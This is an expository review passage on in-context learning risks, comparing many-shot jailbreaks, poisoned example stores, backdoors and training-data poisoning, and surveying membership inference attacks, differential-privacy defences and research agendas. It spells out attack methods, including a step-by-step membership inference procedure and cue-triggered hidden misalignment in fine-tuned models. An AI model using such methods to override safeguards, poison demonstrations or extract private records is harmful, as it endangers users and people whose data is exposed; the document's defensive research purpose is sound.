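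Agents are harder to protect with a filter on incoming prompts. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model, like many of its competitors, is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and to instructions planted in the material an agent reads. The long record of improper shortcuts that Anil and colleagues worry about would build up after the user's request had passed the filter. To catch it, a company would have to check the agent's context and actions throughout the task.

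## How the risks compare with those of fine-tuning

In-context learning differs from fine-tuning mainly in that people can use text in the prompt alone to change a model's behaviour after its developer has finished testing it. An attack through fine-tuning or training data needs some route into the training process, but it changes the weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model and takes more work to find and undo. Demonstrations in a shared template, an example store or an agent's memory have some properties of each, because they don't change the weights but stay in place until someone removes them.

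| | Examples in one user's prompt | Examples in a shared template or store | Fine-tuning or poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Writing a prompt | Adding or editing records | Control of the training, the weights or some of the data |
| Cost of an attack | A long prompt for every request | A few records if retrieval favours them, many if selection is random | Sometimes ten examples or a few hundred documents, then nothing extra per request |
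| Users reached | Usually only the attacker | Everyone whose prompt includes the records | Everyone who uses the model |
| Duration | Until the text leaves the prompt | Until someone removes the records | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Chance to check | Only during use | Before storage and during use | Before training and before release |
| Repair | End the session | Delete the records | Restore earlier weights or train again |
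| Leakage of the examples | High in tests | High in tests with retrieval | Much lower in most tests at similar accuracy |

### Access and cost

Few outsiders can fine-tune a commercial model, but those who can may need very little data to weaken its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though less, so a customer could make a model less safe by accident.

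Many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 took far more examples than fine-tuning did on other models, often a hundred or more, though the counts are not directly comparable because the models differ. A many-shot attacker has to send all the demonstrations with every request, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model does so once and can then ask short questions. Prompting is therefore easier for a single request, but fine-tuning is cheaper for a large number of them.

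An attacker may not need a fine-tuning account either. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on the attacker's data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the trained model. Data poisoning can start with publishing web pages that a developer later collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up a much smaller share of its data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger, so the pretraining result does not show that 250 documents could remove a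 model's safety training.

Not needing training access is therefore a smaller advantage for the in-context attacker than it first appears. The bigger advantage is fast feedback. An attacker who writes a prompt sees the answer within seconds and can try again, whereas one who poisons web pages has to wait for a future model, hope that the developer collects the pages, and guess how later training will affect the result.

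### Backdoors in a direct comparison

In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) planted the same kind of backdoor through in-context learning and through two methods that train few parameters, LoRA and soft prompt tuning. LoRA trains weights added to the model, and soft prompt tuning trains vectors placed before the input. The attacker put a trigger word at the start of some examples and gave those examples a chosen label. With both training methods, the attack succeeded more often as the share of poisoned examples rose. With in-context learning, the success rate stayed close to chance, even when three of the four demonstrations contained the trigger.

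Wen, Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less affected by backdoors. That seems too general, because ICLAttack, the backdoor with correct labels, worked well on larger models. Their set-up was also unfavourable to the attacker, since ICLAttack worked best with more than four poisoned demonstrations and with the trigger at the end of the text. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a handful of demonstrations may be too few to teach a model a new association, while fine-tuning can use hundreds.

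The same researchers found no such difference when an attacker tried to copy a customised model by training another one on its answers. On DBpedia, 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 80% of the time, whichever method its owner had used.

### Reach, duration and repair

A jailbreak in a private chat usually gives a harmful answer only to the person who asked for it, and the model stays unchanged for other users. But the consequences can outlast the session, as when an agent deletes a file or publishes a password.

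The short life of a prompt offers little protection when demonstrations are shared, because the software builds each new prompt from the same source. A poisoned record in a help desk's example store could affect customers for months. But the operator can repair the system without retraining the model, since deleting the record removes its influence from every later prompt. The hard part is finding the record, which is much easier if the operator logs which demonstrations went into each prompt.

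A developer who discovers bad examples in a recent fine-tuning run can go back to the weights saved before it. If the pretraining data was poisoned, there may be no clean version to return to. Further training on ordinary text may help, as it did against Kandpal and colleagues' backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call an attack persistent if it survives further training, a defence, or a change of task. A developer can rarely be certain that nothing has survived, because a model's weights contain no readable record of what it learned from each example.

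### What testing and screening can miss

Developers can test a fine-tuned model at length before release, whereas nobody can test every prompt that users will later write. This advantage of fine-tuning looks much smaller in light of recent work on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under diverse conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

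In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but it gave some when the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the same remark was about a road trip.

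A second experiment mixed ordinary assistant conversations with insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The cue was a system message asking for the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
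| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved all four models. When the cue was present, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also remained misaligned when prompts contained cues related to code. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such measures useful because they often remove the misbehaviour that appears without a cue and reduce the rate when one is present.

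These results also show that the two kinds of risk can combine, because the fault is in the weights but the prompt determines whether it appears. A company could fine-tune a model, test it with plain questions, and then accidentally supply the cue by deploying it with demonstrations formatted as code. Dubiński and colleagues put their cues in questions and system messages rather than demonstrations, so this scenario is a plausible extension of their result that they did not measure.

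If testing the model is unreliable, a developer can screen the training data beforehand, but a dataset that passes may still contain poison. Fendley and colleagues note that poisoned examples with correct labels are generally subtler and harder to detect than ones with changed labels.

Screening an example store has a similar limit, because correctly labelled demonstrations can still do damage. But in-context learning gives the defender a second chance to catch an attack. The harmful text has to be in the prompt for the attack to work, so a filter can examine it together with the query and the answer. When a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the examples responsible may no longer be available to inspect.

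### Membership inference step by step

Researchers have compared the two methods most directly on privacy. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was among the examples given to a model. A successful attack can do harm even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital's classifier uses notes from patients with one disease as demonstrations, learning that a person's note is among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

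Suppose the attacker has a note and knows its correct label. The basic attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits the note as an ordinary query.
2. The service returns a probability for each label, and the attacker reads off the one for the correct label.
3. The attacker compares it with a threshold, chosen by submitting similar notes that are not in the prompt.
4. If the probability is above the threshold, the attacker concludes that the note is one of the demonstrations.

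The attack works because a model tends to be more confident about a text it has just read with its label. A fine-tuned model can be more confident about its training examples in the same way.

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Researchers pay most attention to the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because flags that are often wrong reveal little about anyone.

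### Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, ran this attack on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They compared prompts containing four demonstrations with fine-tuned versions of roughly equal accuracy. The table gives the true positive rate at two false positive rates. CB is a small dataset with three labels.

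| Dataset | Prompt, at 0.1% | Fine-tuned, at 0.1% | Prompt, at 10% | Fine-tuned, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.2% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 10.5% |
| CB | 27.2% | 5.1% | 63.2% | 32.5% |
| SST-2 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 40.2% | 16.7% |
| TREC | 1.9% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% |

At the strict setting, prompts leaked at least five times as much as the fine-tuned model on every dataset. At the looser setting, TREC was the exception, with the fine-tuned model leaking slightly more. The results varied greatly between prompts, partly because each prompt had only four members to find.

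The figures for AG News show that the attack is very good at confirming a suspicion that a particular text is in the prompt, but poor at finding unknown ones. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about an attacker who already suspects a particular text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who checks 12,000 news texts, four of which are in the prompt, would on average flag about 12 texts wrongly and fewer than one correctly. But if the attacker already thinks there is an even chance that one particular text is in the prompt, a positive result raises that probability to more than 99%.

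To match the accuracy of prompts with four examples, the fine-tuned models needed 512 examples for AG News and 5,536 for SST-2, so each example had less influence on the result. Wen, Wang and colleagues attribute the similar gap they found to this weaker influence. On DBpedia, with a false positive rate of 1%, their attack identified 52% of the demonstrations in four-shot prompts but only about 1% of the examples used for LoRA (300 examples) or soft prompt tuning (800 examples), which is no better than guessing. Leakage from prompts also fell when the researchers used eight demonstrations instead of four.

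A developer therefore chooses between a large privacy risk to the few people whose data appears in a prompt and a small risk to the many whose data is used for fine-tuning. The evidence covers only limited forms of fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues trained just the last layer of GPT-2 and a classifier on top, and training all the weights might lead the model to memorise more. They also found that GPT-2 XL leaked less about its prompts than the 117-million-parameter version, so the exact ratios may not hold for today's much larger models.

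### Attacks that need only text

Many services do not return probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks that use only the model's written output. One gives the model the start of a text and compares its continuation with the original. Another repeatedly presents a wrong label in the query and measures how firmly the model keeps to the right one, as a substitute for a confidence score.

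An attack's advantage is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. With one demonstration in the prompt, the best advantage against LLaMA was above 95% on two datasets, so more than 97.5% of the guesses were right. Against GPT-3.5, the best advantage on TREC was over 60%, so more than 80% of the guesses were right. Longer prompts leaked less about each demonstration, and demonstrations in the middle of a prompt were generally safer than those at the ends. Resistance to the attacks did not improve steadily across four versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2023 and January 2024, as some attacks became weaker and others stronger.

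Telling the model not to mention its examples gave little protection. Having another model rewrite each answer protected against the attack based on continuations, but it could not help when the answer was a single label. Combining both measures with artificial demonstrations reduced the strongest attack's advantage from 59% to 11%. The artificial demonstrations were close to gibberish, so a developer using them would probably have lost much of the benefit of including demonstrations.

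### Retrieval exposes the whole store

The attacks so far concern a fixed prompt with a few demonstrations. Retrieval puts every record in the example store at risk, because the system adds the stored records most similar to an attacker's text to the prompt. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, tested this on systems that answer questions about a document the user supplies. If one demonstration were chosen at random from about 11,000 stored news articles, a given article would appear in roughly one prompt in 11,000, but with retrieval, submitting even a paraphrase of the article will probably bring it into the prompt.

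The simpler attack asks a question about a document but supplies only part of it. If the system still answers correctly, it may have found the missing part in its store. On news articles, with the small model Gemma-1.1-2B and a paraphrased text, the attack identified 26.5% of the stored articles at a false positive rate of 1% and 61.9% at 10%. The full attack needs a query for nearly every word of the document. Using only the shortest 10% of the excerpts lowered the identification rates to 19.7% and 52.3%. The attack was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

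An operator can make this harder by rejecting documents that break off mid-sentence. The operator can also run the question once without demonstrations. If the response is that the information is missing, but the model answers correctly with demonstrations, the answer probably came from the store. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried splitting the retrieved records among several prompts and combining the answers. In most cases this reduced the true positive rate at low false positive rates, by up to a factor of five.

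Duan and colleagues had earlier used the same idea for classification, averaging the outputs of 50 prompts with different demonstrations. This reduced the attack's success to nearly that of random guessing and raised classification accuracy, for example from 73.4% to 82.2% on AG News. Each query then takes 50 runs of the model, though 16 gave most of the protection. Averaging makes any single record harder to detect, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attack.

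### Differential privacy and a noisy vote

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise. Take two example stores, D and D′, that differ in one record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceeding that limit. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is negligible and an attacker initially puts the chance that a record is present at 50%, the output can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1, 95% when it is 3 and 99.97% when it is 8. A budget of 8 therefore guarantees very little privacy, although real attacks may fall well short of these maximums.

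Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, use a vote to protect private demonstrations. The system divides the demonstrations into separate groups and builds one prompt from each group, all with the same query. The model answers every prompt, and the system counts the answers for each label. It then adds random noise to each count and returns only the label with the highest noisy count.

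Suppose ten prompts contain four reviews each, and eight of them produce the answer Positive and two Negative. Replacing one review affects only one prompt, so the count can change to 7–3 at worst. The system then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure) to each count. If the noise is −1.5 for Positive and +1.2 for Negative, the original counts become 6.5 and 3.2, and the system returns Positive. Over many draws, it would return Positive 98% of the time with the original review and 92% with the replacement. Someone who sees a single answer can therefore infer little about which review was in the store.

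Noise is most likely to change the result when the vote is close. With a 6–4 vote, the same noise would reverse the majority 24% of the time. Private voting therefore works best when the prompts largely agree, and adding prompts makes the noise smaller relative to the vote count.

### The cost in accuracy

Wu and colleagues used ten prompts with four demonstrations each and set the noise so that one budget covered 10,000 queries. The table shows percent accuracy for a small GPT-3 model.

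| Dataset | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | Vote without noise | One ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| AG News | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| TREC | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

Voting improves results, so a private vote can match or beat one ordinary prompt even though the noise added for privacy lowers performance. Compared with a vote without noise, a privacy budget of 1 lowered performance by 6.7 points on AG News and about one point on SST-2. On the Amazon reviews, the model did just as well with no examples, so leaving the examples out would be the simplest way to protect them.

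These experiments drew on thousands of private examples. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) studied applications that have only a few, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a privacy budget of 4. Its method puts each example in its own prompt and adds up each label's log probabilities across the prompts instead of counting votes, so a confident prediction counts for more than a doubtful one. It limits each value so that no single example dominates the total, then draws the answer at random, favouring labels with high totals.

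| Method | Examples | AG News | DBpedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy vote | 8 | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Summed probabilities | 8 | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| No privacy | 8 | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| Noisy vote | 25 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Summed probabilities | 25 | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |
| No privacy | 25 | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

With eight examples, the noisy vote did worse than using no examples on two of the three datasets. Summing probabilities came within 3 points of the result without privacy protection, but it requires a service that reveals those probabilities. Protection with a privacy budget of 1 left a membership attack little better than guessing on all four datasets tested, including a set of mathematics problems where the attack had been very successful without protection. The accuracy figures for text classification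 were measured with a budget of 4, which gives weaker protection, so they are not evidence that a developer can get that accuracy and the stronger protection together.

Longer answers are harder to protect because two prompts rarely produce the same sentence, so identical answers can't be counted as votes. Wu and colleagues instead vote on words that appear in many of the answers and have the model write a new answer from the winning words. For summaries of conversations, with a privacy budget of 1, the best version of this method scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary. The model scored 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with an ordinary prompt. Other methods protect each generated token separately, but *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that their privacy loss grows with the length of the text. The problem is worse for images,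 since one image can take up hundreds of tokens.

### Audits, retrieval and repeated questions

A mathematical guarantee can be looser than the actual leakage, or fail because of a programming error. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, therefore audit private methods by attack. They insert a distinctive record into the examples half of the time, query the system and guess from the output whether the record is there. The two error rates give a lower bound on the real privacy loss:

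ε ≥ max( log(TPR/FPR), log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An auditor who detects 75% of the inserted records and raises false alarms 25% of the time has shown that ε is at least 1.1.

Leakage from noisy voting increased with the stated privacy budget, as expected. Overall, Choi and colleagues found that existing methods either leaked the record completely or severely reduced performance. This is worse than one would expect from the accuracy tables, partly because the auditor chooses a record that is unusually easy to detect and reads the result immediately after the private vote. An ordinary patient's note would probably leak less, but a privacy guarantee is supposed to cover unusual patients too.

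Retrieval removes one of the main ways these methods limit the noise they add. For AG News, Wu and colleagues drew about 40 of 8,000 examples at random for each query, so a given record was used in about one answer in 200, and they could add less noise. A retriever selects the same record every time someone asks about it, and Kulkarni and colleagues expect the privacy loss to grow quickly after even a few such queries. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) addresses the problem of combining retrieval with differential privacy.

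One advantage of fine-tuning is that a developer can add noise to the gradients during training, and the privacy guarantee then covers the finished weights however many questions people ask. Private voting uses some of its privacy budget on every answer. Wu and colleagues planned for 10,000 queries, while the budget in Romijnders and colleagues' algorithm covers a single response, so a service that answered the same user repeatedly would need more noise or a limit on questions. Generating artificial demonstrations once, with noise, and reusing them avoids this problem. In Romijnders and colleagues' comparison, that approach reached 79.8% on AG News with a budget of 4, about 8 points below ordinary prompting, and it needed a private dataset of roughly 100,000 examples.

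## Proposed research agendas for robust in-context learning

Researchers have proposed several agendas for making in-context learning safer, but they disagree about what the main problem is. Some want to protect the demonstrations better, some want to explain scientifically how models learn from them, and others want a new kind of safety training. One philosopher doubts that developers can remove the weakness without making models much less useful.

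### Protecting the example store

Wang and colleagues ended their 2023 study of edited demonstrations by calling for ways to store, retrieve and verify demonstrations safely. They did not propose a method or a measure of success.

Safe storage depends partly on ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can add records, but these do not help if the developer fills the store from a public dataset that already contains poisoned records.

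Recent work on retrieval has often concerned privacy, though some of it might also limit poisoning. Kulkarni and colleagues' 2026 defence splits the retrieved records among several prompts and combines the answers. If a system takes a majority vote among ten such prompts and eight yield "Positive", an attacker would need to change four votes to reverse the result, and a poisoned record that appears in one prompt can change only one. An attacker who planted many similar records could still reverse the result, because the retriever might put one in every prompt.

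Verification is the hardest of the three. Checking that labels are correct is not enough, because Qiu and colleagues showed in 2026 that correctly labelled demonstrations can still lower accuracy. A better check would measure how a record affects the model's answers to a set of trusted queries, although it would miss a backdoor if none of those queries contained the trigger. DARD does not solve the verification problem, because it relies on a trustworthy store.

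### Explaining how in-context learning works

Anwar and colleagues list 18 challenges in making language models safe, with more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. Their first challenge is that in-context learning is a black box. Developers who don't understand it cannot predict how a prompt will change a model's behavior after release, and testing alone may not reveal the resulting risks.

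The proposed research agendas include eight questions about in-context learning. Four have the clearest consequences for safety: whether in-context learning is pattern-matching or learned optimisation, which behaviours a prompt can specify, whether findings from toy settings apply to real models, and how training choices affect the strength of in-context learning. The rest concern its relation to other kinds of learning, the algorithms transformers can run, the use of interpretability research, and the properties of training text that produce the ability.

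On the pattern-matching view, a model learns many tasks in training and uses the prompt to work out which one to perform. The Bayesian account of jailbreaks is one version of this view. The other view, which researchers call mesa-optimisation, is that training produces a model that runs its own learning algorithm on the prompt.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data might be enough to protect it if demonstrations only select behaviours that the model already has. But if the model can also learn new behaviours from the prompt, an attacker could use demonstrations to teach it some of the dangerous behaviours that developers tried to remove.

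Neither view fully explains in-context learning. Anwar and colleagues point out that pattern-matching theories mostly cover learning from demonstrations, whereas models can also learn from feedback and handle several tasks in one prompt. The best support for mesa-optimisation comes from mathematics and controlled experiments. One proof shows that a transformer with 2*L* layers can imitate *L* steps of gradient descent on a two-layer neural network. This means suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text would produce them.

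Later work has improved prediction more than explanation. For example, Bigelow and colleagues' 2025 formula predicts when a model will adopt certain personas, but does not show what computation the model performs.

Whether anyone can prevent jailbreaking at all depends partly on which behaviours a prompt can specify. An early proof that prompts could make a fixed model compute any function required the model to already store every possible function, so the model had to be unrealistically large. Petrov and colleagues' proof removed that requirement, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that a model of realistic size could be impossible to safeguard. They suggest that a real model's existing knowledge might shorten the very long prompts in the proof, and ask whether designs other than the transformer have the same property.

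Much of the theory concerns toy settings such as linear regression, which may be too simple to reveal much about language. Anwar and colleagues ask for settings closer to language but still simple enough to analyse. Theorists have made limited progress. The 2025 analysis of context hijacking and the 2026 bound on larger models' robustness still rely on linear transformers.

Another approach is to conduct case studies of real language models. In one that Anwar and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model demonstrations with incorrect labels and looked for the parts that responded to them. They found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copied the false information, and called them "false induction heads". A developer might be able to monitor or weaken such heads, but the study covered only classification, and other tasks may use different parts of the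 model.

The last question is whether developers can adjust how strongly a model learns from its prompt. Instruction tuning makes models rely more on what they already know. The variety of tasks in the training data also seems to matter. Some experiments suggest that in-context learning can fade with prolonged training as the model comes to rely on its weights instead. Developers might use these effects to weaken harmful demonstrations, but weakening all in-context learning would remove much of its usefulness.

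### A target for selective resistance

Anil and colleagues propose a more precise goal. They want harmful demonstrations to lose their effect while useful ones keep theirs. Both kinds of task follow the power law, so the goal can be written with two curves, where *h* stands for harmful tasks and *u* for useful ones:

harmful score = C_h · n^(−α_h) + K_h

useful score = C_u · n^(−α_u) + K_u

A lower score means the harmful or correct answer is more likely. A successful defence would bring the exponent α_h close to zero or raise the floor K_h, without worsening the useful curve.

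Suppose both curves have *C* = 20, an exponent of 0.5 and no floor (invented figures). After 100 demonstrations, both scores are 2. If a developer weakens all in-context learning by halving both exponents, both scores are 6.3. This makes the harmful answer much less likely, but it also reduces the probability of the correct answer to the useful task from about 14% to 0.2%. If the developer instead reduces only the harmful curve's exponent, α_h, to zero, the harmful score stays at 20 and the useful score is still 2.

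However, the harmful score is an average, so it can hide exceptions. If 99 requests score 10 and one scores zero, the average is 9.9, yet the model is certain to give the harmful answer to that request. A developer would therefore need to check the worst cases separately.

If demonstrations stop improving a model's answers to a harmless task, the model may have lost the ability to learn from them, or it may already know the task. Anil and colleagues saw the second case after training a model on safe replies. A fair test would use tasks that the model cannot do without demonstrations, such as Kossen and colleagues' task of identifying which researcher wrote a private message.

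Anil and colleagues did not reach their target, but they left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would reach it. Ackerman and Panickssery came closer in 2025, though only in one small model and with at most 48 harmful demonstrations.

Other defences are harder to judge by this standard because researchers usually report only attack success rates. For example, the low rates that Chen and colleagues achieved with SafeEnd do not show whether the defence changed the exponent or only made the attack harder to start.

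### Is the weakness part of the ability?

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, gives a reason to doubt that anyone can fully reach this target. He defines alignment by behaviour: a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, and it should remain so when someone deliberately tries to misuse it. His main argument has five steps:

1. Language models are useful largely because they can pick up new tasks from a prompt.
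2. Learning from a prompt works like temporary fine-tuning, with more demonstrations acting like more training steps.
3. Real fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo safety training. In one study, 100 question-answer pairs led a model to give harmful answers to over 99% of new test requests.
4. Harmful demonstrations in a prompt can therefore undo safety training too, and longer context windows give attackers more room for them.
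5. Developers cannot reliably prevent this without making models less useful and versatile.

The second step is uncertain because, as Millière acknowledges, most of the evidence for it comes from toy models and may not apply to large language models. But the argument does not depend on it, because the many-shot experiments published the following year directly showed that demonstrations can override safety training.

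The last step is the weakest, because a model might learn to respond differently to harmful and useful demonstrations even if both work through the same mechanism. In Bayesian terms, safety training could teach a model that an invented assistant's compliance is poor evidence about how it should behave, while still letting it learn a translation style or a labelling rule from other examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results support this reply, because their model became more resistant and still learned a simple number task from demonstrations. This is strong evidence that resistance can increase without a comparable loss of useful learning. It does not show that a model can resist every harmful prompt, especially one that an attacker designs with the defence in mind.

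Some conflict between safety and usefulness will probably remain, because the same demonstrations can serve different purposes. A moderation team may need to show a model many abusive messages so that the model can write realistic test cases for a filter. Someone planning to harass people could use the same prompt. If nothing in the prompt reliably indicates its purpose, the model must sometimes refuse a legitimate user or help a malicious one. These errors would mostly affect tasks where legitimate and harmful requests look alike, and the model could still learn from prompts about film reviews or tax forms.

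Millière says it is inherently challenging to constrain models without reducing their usefulness, but he does not claim it is impossible. He accepts that this tradeoff might disappear in larger models, though he saw no compelling evidence of this in 2023. He also thinks systems with a very different design might resist these attacks.

His second argument does not depend on demonstrations. Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a way to comfort a grieving person. Training a model to ignore harmful demonstrations would not solve this problem. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) develops the point, arguing that language models, including those built for reasoning, lack a robust ability to notice and resolve such conflicts.

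Millière also considers regulation, and concludes that if anyone with access to an online model can override its safety training through a prompt, keeping the weights private offers less protection than companies suggest. This conclusion understates one advantage of private weights. A company that hosts a model can filter prompts, check answers and close accounts, but it loses these controls once people run the model on their own computers.

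### Government and funders' agendas

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats in-context learning differently in two of its agendas. *Our Research Agenda*, which sets out AISI's own priorities, does not mention in-context learning but covers the related risks under jailbreaks, data poisoning, prompt injection and agent hijacking. AISI plans to build realistic tests for agents, develop stronger attacks to test defences, and measure how much those defences cost and inconvenience users.

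These categories cover most attacks on in-context learning, but a poisoned example store is hard to classify. AISI uses "data poisoning" for attacker-controlled data used to train a model and "prompt injection" for attacker-controlled data given to it in use, so a poisoned demonstration would count as prompt injection. However, many people use "prompt injection" for hidden instructions, and a false product review with the wrong label contains no instruction. A filter that looks only for instructions could do well in tests of prompt injection and still miss that review.

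AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research programme that the institute runs with outside funders, has a section on in-context and continual learning. Its questions overlap with those of Anwar and colleagues. AISI asks how developers can control in-context learning at each stage of training, and whether experiments can confirm or rule out the proposed explanations of how it works, including gradient descent and induction heads. It also asks how long the effects of safety training last when a model has long-term memory and interacts with users over long periods, which matters for agents that reuse records of their own work.

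In the same agenda, AISI lists many-shot jailbreaking as a failure that researchers can explain only after the fact. It wants theories that could have predicted the failure and the simplest setting in which it would be the most likely outcome of training. It also asks for a bound on the number of malicious shots needed to force a given error rate, and knew of no earlier work on this question. The power law and Bigelow and colleagues' formula can estimate similar numbers for particular models and behaviours. A bound would be more useful for safety because it would cover every attack that met stated conditions, including untried ones.

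AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that this programme's first funding round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with support from governments, charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The money covers many kinds of alignment research, so the total does not show how much went to in-context learning. Applications have closed, and AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

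Private funders also use broader categories. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. One of its priorities is "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", where work on many-shot attacks would fit. Backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training are also priorities.

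Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) invites proposals that serve its scientific aims even if they do not match its listed questions. One aim is to explain why models can learn goals that fail under conditions unlike those in training. A prompt with hundreds of harmful demonstrations arguably creates such conditions, so a study of in-context learning could qualify.

Safety researchers also use in-context learning as a tool. Shallow Review's *Inference-time*, an entry in a survey of AI safety agendas, describes research into which rules and examples in a prompt make a model behave better. The survey classifies this research as addressing the average case. An example that improves behaviour on average may still fail against an attacker, who looks for the worst case.

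Company safety reports use similar broad categories. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for instance, discusses adaptive jailbreaks and instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Grouping the risks this way makes sense when one filter can address several of them, but it is then harder to tell whether anyone has tested a model against poisoned demonstrations specifically.

### What each agenda would count as success

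| Agenda | Success would mean | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attackers cannot get harmful demonstrations into an application's prompts | Partial defences, but no reliable way to verify a record |
| Anwar and colleagues | Researchers can explain and predict what a prompt will do, and adjust how strongly a model learns from it | Good predictions for a few behaviours, but no agreed mechanism |
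| Anil and colleagues | Extra harmful demonstrations stop helping attackers, while useful ones still help users | Encouraging results in one small model with up to 48 demonstrations |
| Millière | Models keep to their norms under attack and remain as useful as before | Some selective resistance, but conflicts between norms remain |
| AISI, on learning theory | A proven bound on how many malicious shots an attack needs | Formulas fitted to particular models |
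| AISI, on safeguards | Defences withstand strong attacks in realistic tests at an acceptable cost | Tests of jailbreaks and agents, with no separate category for demonstrations |

Meeting one of these standards could leave other risks unaddressed. Even a perfectly secure example store would not stop a user from writing a many-shot jailbreak. A filter that blocked the jailbreak might satisfy the safeguards agenda without changing the model's exponent.

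The target for selective resistance also offers little protection for classifiers. A developer may have a good reason to reverse the usual labels, for example to make "positive" mean that a medical test found a disease, but an attacker can also reverse them to cause errors. In both cases, a model that follows the demonstrations is using in-context learning as intended, and neither label is a harmful answer that safety training could teach it to avoid. The developer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing who supplied the demonstrations and why, so the defense still depends on secure storage and verification.

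A better explanation of in-context learning could help with both problems, but would not be a defence by itself. AISI asks whether understanding how models update on a prompt would let researchers discover jailbreaks systematically. Developers could use such a method to find weaknesses before release, but attackers could also use it on any model with public weights.

For many-shot jailbreaks, the most informative next experiment would measure how attack success and performance on useful tasks change in the same model as the number of demonstrations grows to several hundred. The attackers should know how the defence works, and the useful tasks should include borderline ones such as labelling toxic comments.
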